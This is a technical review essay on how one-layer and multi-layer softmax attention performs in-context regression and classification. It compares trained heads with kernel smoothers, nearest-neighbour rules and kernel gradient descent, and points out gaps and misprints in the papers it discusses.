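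The transfer experiments used d = 5, n = 200 and σ = 0.01. Three heads, each trained on one family of tasks (affine, ReLU or cosine) with L = 1, reached similar errors on all three families. In a further test on cosine tasks with L = 1, a head trained on affine tasks with L = 1 did well, but heads trained on cosine tasks with L = 0.1 or L = 10 did not. A figure caption in the preprint by Collins and colleagues lists the successful head's training tasks as cosines with L = 1, but the preprint's text and the published version's text, caption and legend all give affine tasks. The published version makes the result more interesting, because the head trained on a different family with the right L did better than the heads trained on the right family with the wrong L.

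Still, the mismatches in this test are extreme. Cosine tasks with L = 0.1 are almost constant, with values between 0.995 and 1, so the function varies by less than the label noise. Training on them gives the head almost no information about how wide its window should be. Results for values such as L = 0.5 and L = 2 would better show how closely the two constants need to match.

### One window for every prompt

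Statisticians usually choose a bandwidth separately for each data set, for instance by hiding each label in turn and seeing which bandwidth best predicts the hidden labels. A single attention head cannot do this because its window reflects the average pretraining task and does not change with the prompt.

When the pretraining tasks come from ReLU families with several values of the steepness L, the noise-free part of the loss is S(w) times the average of L². The head therefore learns the window that would suit the root mean square of the L values. If half the tasks have L = 1 and half have L = 10, the root mean square is 7.1, so the window is too narrow for the smooth tasks and somewhat too wide for the steep ones.

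The same applies to prompt length and noise. A head trained on 20 examples has too wide a window for a prompt of 2,000, and one trained on clean labels averages too few points when the labels are noisy. Changing the temperature at test time can widen or narrow the window, but someone has to choose the new value. So it is accurate to say that pretraining adapts the weights to smoothness, but misleading to say that the head adapts to the smoothness of the function in each prompt.

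### What linear attention gets wrong on these tasks

A linear head has no window to adjust. Collins and colleagues show that on ReLU tasks with inputs spread evenly over the sphere, its error is at least L²/3 for every M and every prompt length, while the bound for the softmax head shrinks as n grows.

The proof, however, relies on a linear head's inability to reproduce a constant function and has little to do with windows. If the head predicts 3 at q, it must predict −3 at −q. The L²/3 in the bound is the variance of the random offset b, and the proof applies equally to affine tasks. Giving the head a constant term would remove most of the error. In five dimensions, the best affine approximation to a two-sided ReLU task leaves an average squared error of only about 0.01L², about 30 times smaller than the theorem's bound. This remaining error does come from the kink, and a longer prompt would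 not remove it.

Collins and colleagues compared softmax and linear attention directly on two-dimensional inputs. They trained each head for 15,000 steps on randomly shifted cosine curves around a circle, at three levels of steepness, and report that softmax attention reached a small error by adapting its window. Their appendix gives the curves as ν cos(θ − b), where θ is the angle of the input and ν is 0, 1.5 or 6. On a circle, this is a linear function of the input, which linear attention handles well, so the formula is probably a misprint for one in which ν sets the number of waves around the circle.

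The lower bound is also specific to one layer. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) shows that transformers with several single-head layers can reach the best possible rate for smooth functions, using linear attention in the proof. These networks approximate local polynomial estimators, which fit a small polynomial around the query instead of averaging as a kernel smoother does. For functions with a bounded Lipschitz constant, the best possible error shrinks as n^(−2/(d+2)), and a kernel smoother with an ideal window also achieves this rate. The bound that Collins and colleagues prove for their trained head shrinks only as n^(−1/(d+2)), largely because of the gap in their range for w. In five dimensions, 100 times as many examples cut the error to 27% at the best rate and to 52% at the rate in their bound.

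Local polynomials gain more when the functions are even smoother. The best possible rate for a function with smoothness α is n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where α = 1 is the Lipschitz case and a higher α means better-behaved derivatives. The networks reach this rate for every α above zero with a parameter count that grows only as log n. So the failure of one linear head on ReLU tasks is weak evidence about what deeper networks with linear attention can do.

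### Which directions matter

Smoothness can also differ between input directions. The price of a house may change quickly with floor area and not at all with the house number. A head that measures distance using both will give some houses more weight just because their house numbers are similar.

Collins and colleagues study linear tasks whose labels depend on the same k directions of a d-dimensional input in every task. The rest of the input is random. They prove that the best M is then a multiple of the projection onto the k relevant directions, so the head ignores the others.

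A small example shows the benefit. Each input has two coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1, and the label is the first coordinate. The query is (1, 1), so the right answer is 1, and the context contains (1, −1) with label 1 and (−1, 1) with label −1. If M is the identity, both context points get a score of 0 and the head predicts 0. If M keeps only the first coordinate, the scores are 1 and −1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the prediction is 0.76.

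In the proof, similarity in the irrelevant directions acts as a random multiplier on each label's weight. Lowering the largest multiplier always lowers the loss, so the loss is lowest when all the multipliers are equal. They are equal for every prompt only if M is zero in the irrelevant directions.

The gain could be large. If the error shrinks as n^(−2/(d+2)), then reducing d from ten to two changes the rate from n^(−1/6) to n^(−1/2). With 50 examples, this lowers the factor from 0.52 to 0.14, ignoring constants.

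The theorem requires either labels with no noise or a prompt with exactly two examples. The tasks must be linear with no offset, and M must be symmetric. The size of M in the relevant directions is also capped, so the most similar context point can get at most e² (about 7.4) times the weight of the least similar one. The version in the appendix allows e⁴ (about 55) when there is no noise. Without noise, a long prompt favours a very narrow window, so the cap probably prevents the head from learning the window it otherwise would. The result therefore concerns the direction of a wide window and does not show that a head learns direction and width together.

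The experiments go well beyond these conditions. They used ten-dimensional inputs with two relevant directions, 50 examples and σ = 0.01, with five runs per setting. The tasks were affine functions with an offset of 2, squares, and cosines. Collins and colleagues tracked the ratio of M's size in the irrelevant directions to its smallest size in the relevant ones. With softmax attention, this ratio and the test error both fell during training for all three kinds of task. This is better evidence for the projection than the theorem is, because the labels were noisy and two of the three families were not linear.

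A linear head trained on the same tasks as a control learned no meaningful structure, which was close to inevitable. Squares and cosines have the same value at x and −x, while a linear head's predictions at q and −q always have opposite signs, so it does best on these tasks by predicting zero. On the affine tasks, the offset of 2 is larger than any slope and acts only as noise for a linear head. No run used plain linear tasks, the one case where a linear head would have benefited much from learning the relevant directions.

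## When does training produce a nearest-neighbour rule?

A softmax head becomes the nearest-neighbour rule as its window width goes to zero. Training shrinks the window this way if the nearest example's label equals the target and the other labels carry no information about it. If the nearest example's label is only a noisy or approximate version of the target, as in the tasks of Collins and colleagues, the best window has a nonzero width.

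The window must be narrower when the closest context point is less clearly the closest. A lemma in *Diagonalized Attention for Individualized Regression* (2026) shows that if the highest of n scores exceeds every other score by at least g, the other points together get at most (n − 1)e^(−g) of the weight. With 100 context points, a lead of 9.2 keeps the others below 1%. On the unit sphere with M = wI, the lead is w/2 times the difference in squared distance. To reach a lead of 9.2, w must be about 184 if the second-closest point's squared distance is larger by 0.1, and about 1,840 if it is larger by 0.01. Two points can be almost equally close to the query, so no finite w works for every prompt.

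### A head trained on nearest-neighbour labels

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, proved that gradient descent makes a single softmax attention layer converge to the nearest-neighbour rule. In their set-up, the context inputs and the query are drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere. The labels are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1, such as a fair coin flip of +1 or −1 for each point. The training target is the label of the context point closest to the query, so the task has no underlying function.

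Each token has one extra entry, which is 1 for the query and 0 for the context points. The value matrix is frozen, so the head outputs a weighted average of labels, and training changes only the scores. All the score weights start at zero except one, which keeps the query from attending to itself by subtracting a large number s from the score of its own token. For n examples in d dimensions, s must start at 2 log(nd) or higher, which is about 11 when n = 32 and d = 8, and the theorem sets further lower limits.

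The proof begins by reducing the whole weight matrix to two numbers. Averaged over prompts, the products of different labels vanish, so the gradient depends only on the positions of the inputs. Rotating all the inputs together changes nothing either, so M stays a multiple wI of the identity, and every other weight except s stays at zero. The head's prediction is then

ŷ = Σᵢ yᵢ exp(w xᵢ·q) / (Σⱼ exp(w xⱼ·q) + exp(w − s))

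The loss is still not convex in w and s, so the proof tracks both parameters directly during training. It shows that s rises throughout, while w rises until it reaches a fixed fraction of s. Both grow without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps, and w stays below s. The attention window shrinks to zero, attention to the query's own token vanishes, and the training loss tends to zero if the prompt has at least about √d log d examples.

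The theorem does not give a rate for this, but a rough calculation suggests it is slow. In three dimensions, the dot products xᵢ·q are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the mean squared error is about 0.19n/w when w is much larger than n. With ten examples, w must reach about 190 for an error of 0.01 and 1,900 for an error of 0.001. Nearly all of this error comes from prompts in which two points are almost tied for nearest.

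### Prompts unlike the training prompts

Near ties also limit what Li and colleagues could prove about new kinds of prompt. They keep the inputs on the sphere and the labels between −R and R, but otherwise allow any test distribution, including labels that depend on the inputs. After T training steps, the head's mean squared distance from the nearest-neighbour prediction is at most of order

R²n²T^(−cδ) + R² · P(near tie)

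for every δ, where c is positive and depends on n and d. A near tie means that some point with a different label has a squared distance within δ of the smallest. The head therefore copies the nearest neighbour on any prompts that keep the query clear of the boundary between labels. For whole-number labels, rounding the output then gives exactly the nearest label. (The step count printed for this last result is of order log(Mn)/δ for M possible labels. The bound gives that figure for log T, so the number of steps is exponentially larger.)

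The simulations started from random Gaussian weights instead of the special starting point, with prompts of 16 to 64 examples in 8 or 16 dimensions. The training loss still fell towards zero, though more slowly for longer prompts and higher dimensions. On test prompts with a margin of δ = 0.1, the error fell much faster than the training loss.

That test was easier than its margin makes it look. The procedure places the query on one of the context points, so every test prompt contains the query's own input with its label. If any other point is too close to the query, the procedure moves it to the opposite side of the sphere. Random points in 8 or 16 dimensions usually lie much farther away than the margin requires. The result shows that the head can look up an exact match, but not that it follows the nearest-neighbour rule when the query matches no context point.

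### Which labels reward a vanishing window

Averaging labels increases the loss in this set-up. Suppose a head gives weight a to the nearest point and 1 − a to one other. Since the two labels are uncorrelated and the target is the nearest one, the expected squared error is 2(1 − a)², which is zero at a = 1. If the labels are instead noisy readings of a constant function, with noise variance σ², the error is σ²(a² + (1 − a)²), which is lowest when the two points get equal weight (a = 1/2).

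The vanishing window depends on two choices. The training target is a label from the prompt, including any randomness in it, rather than the value of a function at the query, as in ordinary regression. Neighbouring labels also share no information, so the second neighbour's label does not help predict the first's. In effect, the head learns to imitate a nearest-neighbour teacher. Li, Duan and Liang also found a vanishing window, using noise-free labels and prompts that contain exact copies of the query.

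Averaging can also help when the query is noisy. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025, *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*) trained a layer to clean up a corrupted token, using related tokens as context. A single softmax averaging step gave better answers than retrieving any one context token exactly.

### Why one pass cannot count votes

The k-nearest-neighbour rule takes a majority vote among the k closest points. Wu and Cao (2026) proved in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* that slightly widening the softmax window is not enough to compute this vote. For every odd k from 3 to n − 2, and for any finite weights, there is a prompt on which a single pass of one softmax layer gets the vote wrong. This happens even without near ties, when successive neighbours differ in distance by a fixed margin.

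A softmax head weights each point by its distance, which makes it hard to implement a nearest-neighbour vote, where a point's vote depends on its distance rank. Dividing by the sum of the weights scales all votes equally, so it cannot change the sign of the answer. Apart from that scaling, the answer is a constant plus a sum of labels, each multiplied by a strength that depends only on that point's own distance and position in the prompt.

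For k = 3, suppose the three nearest points are A, B and C, with A the closest.

- If A votes one way and B and C the other, B and C must win. Their combined strength must therefore exceed A's.
- Now move two other points in front of A and leave A, B and C where they are. A is the third neighbour, and B and C no longer count. If the two newcomers disagree, A decides the vote, even when B and C both oppose it. A's strength must therefore exceed that of B and C combined.

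The strengths have not changed between the two prompts, so both conditions cannot hold.

Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, removes the obstacle. The layer runs k times, adding a token to the prompt each time. In each run, the head picks the nearest unused point, adds its label to a running total and adds its position code to a record. Each token's position code is a vector at right angles to all the others. On later runs, the record lowers the scores of the points already picked.

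The penalty must be strong enough to lower a used point's score below that of every unused point. Dot products on the sphere lie between −1 and 1, so a penalty of 2w is always enough. Suppose three context points have dot products 0.87, 0 and −0.5 with the query, and labels +1, −1 and −1. In units of w, the layer picks the point at 0.87 on the first run. On the second run that point's score is −1.13, so the layer picks the point at 0. On the third run the scores are −1.13, −2 and −0.5, so it picks the last point. The three labels sum to −1, the correct majority, while the nearest neighbour alone would give +1. The original query and the tokens the layer has written score −1 or lower, and the layer never picks them.

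### What training on one step teaches

Wu and Cao also proved that gradient descent finds these weights. The training data resemble those of Li, Cao and colleagues, with coin-flip labels as the standard case, and the value matrix is again fixed. Training covers only the first step, where the model must output the nearest point's label and position code. When the scores start at zero, w and the penalty both grow without limit, the ratio of the penalty to w tends to 2, and the loss tends to zero. The trained layer still computes the vote for any k when it runs k times.

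The ratio of 2 also matters for the earlier proof, in which Li, Cao and colleagues argue that the loss vanishes as long as w and s − w both grow without limit. This condition is slightly too weak, because if every context point lies in the hemisphere opposite the query, a penalty below 2w can leave the query's own token with the highest score. Such prompts are rare (about 1 in 65,000 for 16 examples), so the flaw has almost no practical effect.

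The theorem on k neighbours falls well short of showing that a model discovers how to count votes, because the target for the first step already includes the position code that the mechanism needs to mark a point as used. The full statement also requires n to be at least 100√d, which means 317 examples in ten dimensions, but the experiments used 20 and 40.

Even so, the experiments match the theory well. With 40 examples in ten dimensions, Wu and Cao compared the step-by-step model with separate models trained to give the k-neighbour answer in a single pass.

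| Model | k = 3 accuracy | k = 5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One head, one layer, written steps | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| One head, one layer, single pass | 74.7% | 68.8% |
| Four heads, one layer, single pass | 75.1% | 68.5% |
| One head, two layers, single pass | 74.7% | 69.2% |
| Always answering with the nearest label | 75% | 68.75% |

The last row is the calculated score of a rule that always predicts the nearest label. With coin-flip labels, the nearest label differs from the majority of three only when the other two labels are both the opposite, which happens a quarter of the time. The single-pass models score almost exactly the same as this rule, and they predict the nearest label with 97.9% to 100% accuracy. Training on three- or five-neighbour labels therefore produced a one-neighbour rule, even in models with extra heads or a second layer, which the impossibility proof does not cover.

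This does not mean that their windows had vanished. With labels of +1 and −1, the sign of the average equals the nearest label whenever the nearest point has more than half of the weight. (The test prompts had a distance margin of 0.1. Forty successive neighbours cannot all be that far apart on a sphere of diameter 2, so the test must have used a looser margin than the impossibility proof.)

### Picking out one token

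If softmax is good at singling out a point, it should beat linear attention most clearly on a task that requires only that. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a task, in which the label depends on one token whose position changes from prompt to prompt. Unlike prompts for in-context regression, these prompts contain no labels. The weights store one direction for identifying the relevant token and another for predicting the label from it, so only the token's position is unknown.

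In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of attention on two versions of this task. In the "spiked" version, the relevant token is shifted along the marking direction by √ν, where ν is the signal strength. In the "max" version, tokens further along the marking direction are more likely to be the relevant one, and the probability that the furthest token is relevant approaches 1 as ν grows.

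In both versions, one softmax head with the right weights is Bayes-optimal. The best prediction averages the candidate answers from all the tokens, weighting each by the probability that its token is the relevant one. Given the prompt, these probabilities are exactly a softmax of the tokens' positions along the marking direction. The best sharpness, the counterpart of w, is √ν in the spiked version and ν in the max version. So even though the task is only to find one token, the best head spreads its weight as long as the relevant token is uncertain, and it selects a single token only in the limit of a perfect signal.

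Linear attention, here with weights of 1 plus the score, does much worse. An error of 1 corresponds to always answering zero. In the spiked version with n tokens, the lowest error for linear attention is

n(n − 1) / (n² + ν(n − 1))

For a strong signal, the linear error falls like n/ν. (The printed limit, n/((n − 1)ν), does not follow from the formula.) The softmax error falls exponentially in ν. With two tokens, raising ν from 10 to 20 lowers the linear error from 0.14 to 0.08 and the softmax error from about 0.019 to 0.0012.

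The gap is wider in the max version with a perfect signal. Softmax reaches zero error at every length, while the best linear head has an error of 0.34 with two tokens, 0.66 with ten and 0.93 with a hundred. A linear head cannot suppress many irrelevant tokens at once, so on long prompts it does little better than always answering zero.

Part of softmax's advantage comes from adjusting to prompt length rather than from selecting tokens. When ν = 0, the prompt contains no information about the position, so the best predictor averages all the tokens. If prompts have one, two or three tokens with equal probability, softmax has an error of 0.39 and linear attention 0.50, because only softmax adjusts its average to the length. Duranthon and colleagues also tried a normalized attention function that grows more slowly than the exponential. It handled varying lengths well but fell further behind softmax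 as prompts grew, so both the normalization and the exponential matter.

These figures assume unlimited training data. When the number of training prompts is only a few times the dimension, softmax is no longer optimal, but it still had a lower error than linear attention in every setting tested. That comparison uses a formula derived with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but direct training runs agreed closely with the formula.

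Softmax can also select a whole cluster of tokens instead of a single token. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, studied infinitely long prompts whose tokens form several Gaussian clusters of the same shape. In this setting, a softmax head computes a linear function of the query plus an average of the cluster centres, with weights that depend on the query. Linear attention mixes the clusters in the same proportions for every query. However, the softmax head does not copy a single token at any finite M.

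### When the name is literal

Training moves a softmax head towards a nearest-neighbour rule only on some tasks. The prompt must contain the right answer as one of its labels, the attention scores must identify that label, and the other labels must not help to correct it. Coin-flip labels with a nearest-neighbour target meet these conditions, as do noise-free labels when the prompt contains an exact copy of the query. The head matches the rule exactly only in the limit, because at any finite stage of training it still blends labels when two points are nearly tied for nearest.

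With noisy labels, the trained head is only loosely a nearest-neighbour rule. Collins and colleagues call theirs a "nearest-neighbors predictor", but with a window of moderate width it is a kernel smoother. Whether the difference matters depends on w and the spacing of the points. With 20 random points on the sphere in five dimensions, as in most of their runs, the highest score x·q exceeds the next by 0.13 on average. At w = 5, a runner-up at that distance gets about half as much weight as the nearest point, so the head is averaging. At w = 100, the runner-up gets a few millionths of the nearest point's weight, so the head is a nearest-neighbour rule on most prompts, even though it was not trained to be one.

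## Is a kernel smoother itself a form of gradient descent?

In a loose sense, a single layer of kernel smoothing is a form of gradient descent. A softmax head that averages the context labels also takes one step of kernel gradient descent if the step size may depend on the query and the context. Finding that a trained head acts as a kernel smoother is therefore not evidence against the gradient-descent account. To distinguish the two accounts, we need either to compare the head with a gradient step of fixed size or to study a network with more layers.

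### One step from the zero function

Ordinary gradient descent adjusts a list of weights, while kernel gradient descent adjusts a whole function f. This requires a kernel k(x, x′), which is a symmetric measure of the similarity between two points. The matrix of similarities among any set of points must have no negative eigenvalues. The dot product is a kernel, and so is the Gaussian exp(−r²/2h²), where r is the distance between the two points.

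The loss is the usual one, (1/2n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². It falls if f rises where it is below a label and drops where it is above one. Correcting f only at the context points would not help with a new query, so the kernel spreads each correction to nearby inputs. One step of size η gives

f_new(q) = f(q) + (η/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) k(xᵢ, q)

If f starts as the zero function, the residuals yᵢ − f(xᵢ) are just the labels, and the first step gives

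f₁(q) = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, q)

With the dot product as the kernel, this is the gradient step that linear attention takes. With a Gaussian kernel, the sum is the numerator of a kernel smoother. A softmax head with unit-length inputs, M = wI and output weight a divides that numerator by Σⱼ k(xⱼ, q), so it takes the same step with

η(q) = a·n / Σⱼ k(xⱼ, q)

Von Oswald and colleagues noted in 2022 that one gradient step amounts to kernel smoothing, but their formula lacks the softmax denominator, which makes the step size depend on the query. Suppose the three context points on the circle are at 30°, 90° and 180°, with labels 1, 2 and 4 and w = 1. For a query at 0°, the kernel values add up to 1.38, so the softmax step size is 2.18 and the prediction is 1.56. A kernel step with η fixed at 2.18 gives the same prediction there. For a query at 270°, the kernel values add up to 0.73, so the softmax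 step size rises to 4.13 and the prediction is 2.71, while the fixed step gives 1.43.

Calling the softmax update gradient descent uses the term loosely, because a gradient step normally has the same size for all queries. If the size could be anything at each query, almost any prediction would count as a gradient step and the description would be uninformative. It is somewhat informative here because the softmax step size follows a fixed formula that does not involve the labels.

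The formula also has a justification in weighted least squares. Suppose we fit a single number c to the labels and weight each squared error by closeness to the query. The loss is ½ Σᵢ k(xᵢ, q)(c − yᵢ)². Its slope at c = 0 is −Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, q), and its curvature is Σᵢ k(xᵢ, q) everywhere. A gradient step from c = 0 with step size one over the curvature lands exactly on the minimum, which is the smoother's prediction. With a = 1, the head therefore solves this regression problem for each query in one step.

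When inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, the step size hardly varies in long prompts, because the average kernel value around a query approaches the same number everywhere as the prompt grows. Softmax attention then approaches kernel gradient descent with a fixed step. Collins and colleagues assume such inputs in their long-prompt theory, so kernel smoothing and fixed-step kernel gradient descent nearly coincide there. For 100 random points on a circle, the softmax denominator typically varies by about 6% of its mean at w = 1 and by about 41% at w = 100.

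### How stacked layers take further steps

Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, show how a deep network can continue from this first step. They replace softmax with a kernel, so the weight of context point i is k(xᵢ, q), without dividing by the sum of the weights.

Each token carries an input and a label entry, and the query's label entry starts at zero. Each layer subtracts from every label entry a multiple of the kernel-weighted sum of the context points' label entries. After one layer, the label entry of context point i has changed from yᵢ to the residual yᵢ − f₁(xᵢ), and the query's label entry is −f₁(q), where f₁ is the predictor after one step of kernel gradient descent. The next layer applies the same operation to the residuals, which is the second gradient step. Cheng and colleagues prove by induction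 that the query's label entry after any number of layers is minus the prediction of kernel gradient descent after that many steps.

They also show when this procedure is optimal. Suppose the labels come from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by a kernel. If the attention function is that same kernel, the prediction approaches the Bayes-optimal one as the number of layers grows. (The step size must be below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. The printed condition, that it be below the matrix's norm, appears to be a slip.)

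With softmax, the same weights give the same update, except that each step is divided by Σⱼ k(xⱼ, ·). In the circle example at w = 1, the smoothed values at the three context points are 1.61, 2.07 and 3.21, so the residuals are −0.61, −0.07 and 0.79. Smoothing these residuals at the query gives −0.33, so a second step with a = 1 moves the prediction from 1.56 to 1.24.

If the steps continue indefinitely with the same window, the prediction converges to 0.85, whereas the Bayes-optimal prediction for the matching Gaussian process is 0.78. The gap comes from softmax's division by the sum of kernel values. In the limit, softmax attention multiplies each label by the sum of kernel values at that label's point, fits the products exactly with the kernel, and divides by the sum of kernel values at the query. The resulting predictor passes through every context label and reproduces constant functions,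 but it generally differs from the Bayes-optimal predictor.

### What the trained models learned

Cheng and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs from the unit sphere, with labels drawn from Gaussian processes that used a linear, ReLU or exponential similarity function. The ReLU function, which replaces negative scores with zero, is not a true kernel, so they flipped the sign of its negative eigenvalues. They compared linear, ReLU, exponential and softmax attention on each kind of label.

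Among the attention functions other than softmax, the one that matched the labels gave the lowest error, as the theory suggests. With ReLU attention on ReLU labels, the error stayed well above Bayes-optimal, and more layers did not seem to close the gap. A model with one linear and one exponential head did as well as the better single head on purely linear or purely exponential labels, and beat both single heads on a mixture. Each data set had its own trained model, so the experiment does not show that a single network can adapt its kernel to the prompt.

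Softmax did surprisingly well on the exponential labels. With three layers, it beat the matching exponential attention on prompts with six or more examples. With 14 examples, exponential attention was nearly as good as softmax by six layers, and with six examples, exponential attention was better from five layers on. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that softmax needs fewer steps but uses the data less efficiently. The limit of 0.85 instead of 0.78 is consistent with softmax using the data less efficiently.

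In *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) solved the kernel equations iteratively, with and without dividing the kernel weights by their sum. Both versions needed a similar number of iterations. With division, the largest stable step size stayed nearly constant as prompts grew longer, whereas without division it shrank substantially. Division therefore lets a network with fixed weights use the same step size on short and long prompts.

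There is partial evidence that training finds these weights. Cheng and colleagues prove that, for suitable input distributions, the training loss has a stationary point (where its gradient is zero) at which every layer's M is a multiple of the identity, after correcting for the spread of the inputs. This result covers softmax, but a stationary point need not be a minimum. In their experiments with three layers and 30 examples, M approached this form in most cases, but a few matrices stopped some distance away.

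### The objection that softmax is not a kernel

Collins and colleagues object that this theory guarantees good predictions only if the attention function equals the kernel that generated the labels. Softmax cannot meet that condition because a kernel must be symmetric and softmax is not. In the circle example, the point at 30° gives the point at 90° a weight of 0.34, but the point at 90° gives the point at 30° a weight of 0.31.

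The objection is correct that optimality isn't guaranteed, but softmax layers can still correct residuals. For a Gaussian kernel, dividing each row of the kernel matrix by its sum leaves all the eigenvalues between 0 and 1. With a = 1, each step therefore shrinks every component of the residuals, as long as the context points are distinct. Yan and colleagues build on the same row-by-row division to construct a transformer with ordinary softmax attention that approximates Gaussian kernel ridge regression. Its fully connected layers approximately recover the sums that softmax divides out. They prove that such weights exist, but not that training finds them.

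Collins and colleagues have another, stronger objection. In the theory of Cheng and colleagues, training adapts M to the inputs, and the choice of attention function determines which labels the network can predict well. The stationary points do not determine the multiple w, which sets the width of the window for softmax. The theorem of Collins and colleagues is about w, although only for a single layer.

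### Trained heads on a classification task

*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) directly compares trained heads with the matching gradient steps on a classification task. Each prompt has its own random prototype vectors on the unit sphere, one per class, and an input belongs to the class of its nearest prototype. The prompt contains an equal number of labelled examples from each class, but not the prototypes. The main runs used five classes, 100 examples and five dimensions.

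Each label is a list with a 1 in the position of its class and 0 elsewhere. A single head computes a weighted sum of these lists, using its attention weights, which gives one score per class. A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

A gradient step on this loss looks almost the same as in regression. A linear classifier with zero weights gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C, so one step produces the scores

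(η/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − 1/C)(xᵢ·q)

The 1/C term adds the same number to every class score, so removing it leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives linear attention. Attention with a kernel in place of the dot product computes one step of kernel gradient descent. With a Gaussian kernel and the step size η(q), this is softmax attention. The linear head has one free parameter, its step size, while the softmax head has two, w and a.

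To see whether training finds these solutions, Dragutinović and colleagues tuned the free parameters of each step by grid search and compared the results with trained heads. They measured the distance between the predicted probabilities and how similarly the predictions changed when the query moved slightly. For 512 prompts, they also compared the loss, the probability of the correct class and the entropy of the prediction (how spread out the probabilities are).

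The linear head closely matched its gradient step. The softmax head matched its adaptive kernel step almost exactly in five dimensions and slightly less well in ten, apparently because *a* was still growing when training stopped. In two dimensions, the slopes of the predictions were too unstable to compare.

The learned matrices also resembled the constructed ones, so Dragutinović and colleagues could read w and a off the weights. In one three-dimensional run, a was 7.15 and w was about 11, which corresponds to a bandwidth of 0.30. A step with these values matched the head well, and much better than one with a = 5 and w of about 8.8.

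This is good evidence that training reduces several full matrices to two numbers, but not that the head implements gradient descent rather than kernel smoothing. The adaptive kernel step has the same formula as a softmax head with M = wI, so a kernel smoother followed by an output weight would have matched the trained head equally well.

In some runs, mostly those with few classes, the head instead learned to attend to the points farthest from the query and subtract their labels. This corresponds to negative w and a. The attention function is then larger for opposite points than for identical ones, which is impossible for a kernel, so a kernel gradient step does not describe this solution. The smoothing formula still describes it, with the window centred on the point opposite the query.

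In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added a fully connected layer and drew all training prompts from a small, fixed number of prototype sets. With 4, 8 or 16 sets, the ability to learn from the prompt appeared and then faded, as the model apparently memorized the sets. With 16 sets, the weights resembled the kernel step when this ability peaked, but not at the end of training.

### Window shape or step size?

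Softmax attention did better than linear attention on this task. For points on a circle, the linear head had trouble with classes that occupied small, crowded regions, because many fairly close points of another class could outweigh the query's own neighbours. Dragutinović and colleagues removed the window and the adaptive step size in turn to see which gave softmax its advantage.

| Model | Window fitted to the task | Step size adapts to the query | Result |
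|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | no | no | worse than softmax |
| Softmax attention with w fixed at 1 | no | yes | adaptation helps little |
| Kernel gradient step, tuned | yes | no | accuracy about equal to softmax, higher loss |
| Softmax attention | yes | yes | best |

The fitted window accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The adaptive step size improves only the confidence of the predictions. In a crowded region, several classes are likely to be close, so a smaller step is right because it gives less extreme probabilities. In a sparse region, a larger step is safe. When Dragutinović and colleagues placed queries in the most crowded or the emptiest part of a circle, the best fixed step sizes for the two cases differed, so no single step size was best for both.

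The two models were almost certain to tie in accuracy, because the step size multiplies all class scores by the same positive number and so cannot change which class has the highest score. Only a difference in window width could make their accuracy differ.

That is the main thing that does not carry over to regression, where the step size multiplies the prediction, so a wrong step size gives a wrong answer, as with 1.43 and 2.71 in the circle example. A kernel step with a fixed size would predict values that are too small in sparse regions and too large in crowded ones. The algebra carries over, since the squared loss and the cross-entropy loss have the same gradient at zero up to a constant that the final softmax ignores. The importance of the window also carries over, which fits the regression experiments of Collins and colleagues.

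### Observations that would separate the descriptions

A smoother and a kernel step of fixed size behave differently far from every context point, where all the Gaussian kernel values are tiny. The fixed step returns almost zero, its starting value, while the smoother divides by the equally tiny sum of the kernel values and returns roughly the nearest label. In the circle example with w = 10, if the two agree for a query at 0°, then at 270° the softmax head predicts 3.98 and the fixed step predicts 0.0007. One layer is enough for this test, and the softmax formula shows that the head behaves like the smoother. However, the test only shows that the step size adapts.

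How the error falls with n can show whether a network takes one step or several. If the labels have no noise and the weights stay fixed while the prompt grows, the error of a single smoothing step stops falling once the bias from its window dominates. Further steps reduce that bias, so the error can keep falling.

Statisticians have studied this kind of repeated correction for decades. *L₂ boosting in kernel regression* (2009) traces the one-correction version, "twicing", to Tukey in 1977. Smoothing the residuals once and adding the result acts like a higher-order kernel, which reduces bias without changing the order of the variance. If the bandwidth is chosen for each n, a single smoother's error on smooth functions falls at best as n^(−4/(d+4)). One correction can improve this to n^(−8/(d+8)) if the functions are smooth enough. In five dimensions, ten times as many examples would cut the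 error to 36% of its previous value with a single smoother and 24% with one correction. A single smoother already reaches the best possible rate on functions that are only Lipschitz, so this test needs tasks with smoother functions.

Whether the correction works also depends on the kernel. *A new Kernel Regression approach for Robustified L₂ Boosting* (2022) reports that the smoothing matrix has only positive eigenvalues for a Gaussian kernel but some negative ones for the Epanechnikov kernel. A negative eigenvalue makes each correction enlarge part of the residual, and in the paper's simulations, repeated correction with the Epanechnikov kernel did not reduce the bias. Softmax layers are therefore better suited to taking several steps than layers using the form of sparse attention that corresponds to the Epanechnikov kernel.

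These statisticians usually describe the procedure as improving a smoother. *Recursive bias estimation for multivariate regression smoothers* (2011) derives it as repeated bias correction and shows that it coincides with L₂ boosting, which repeatedly refits the residuals. If S is the smoothing matrix, the predictions at the context points after k rounds are (I − (I − S)ᵏ)y. The same formula describes k softmax layers that take kernel gradient steps with a = 1. Whether later layers work on the residuals of earlier ones therefore matters more than what the procedure is called.

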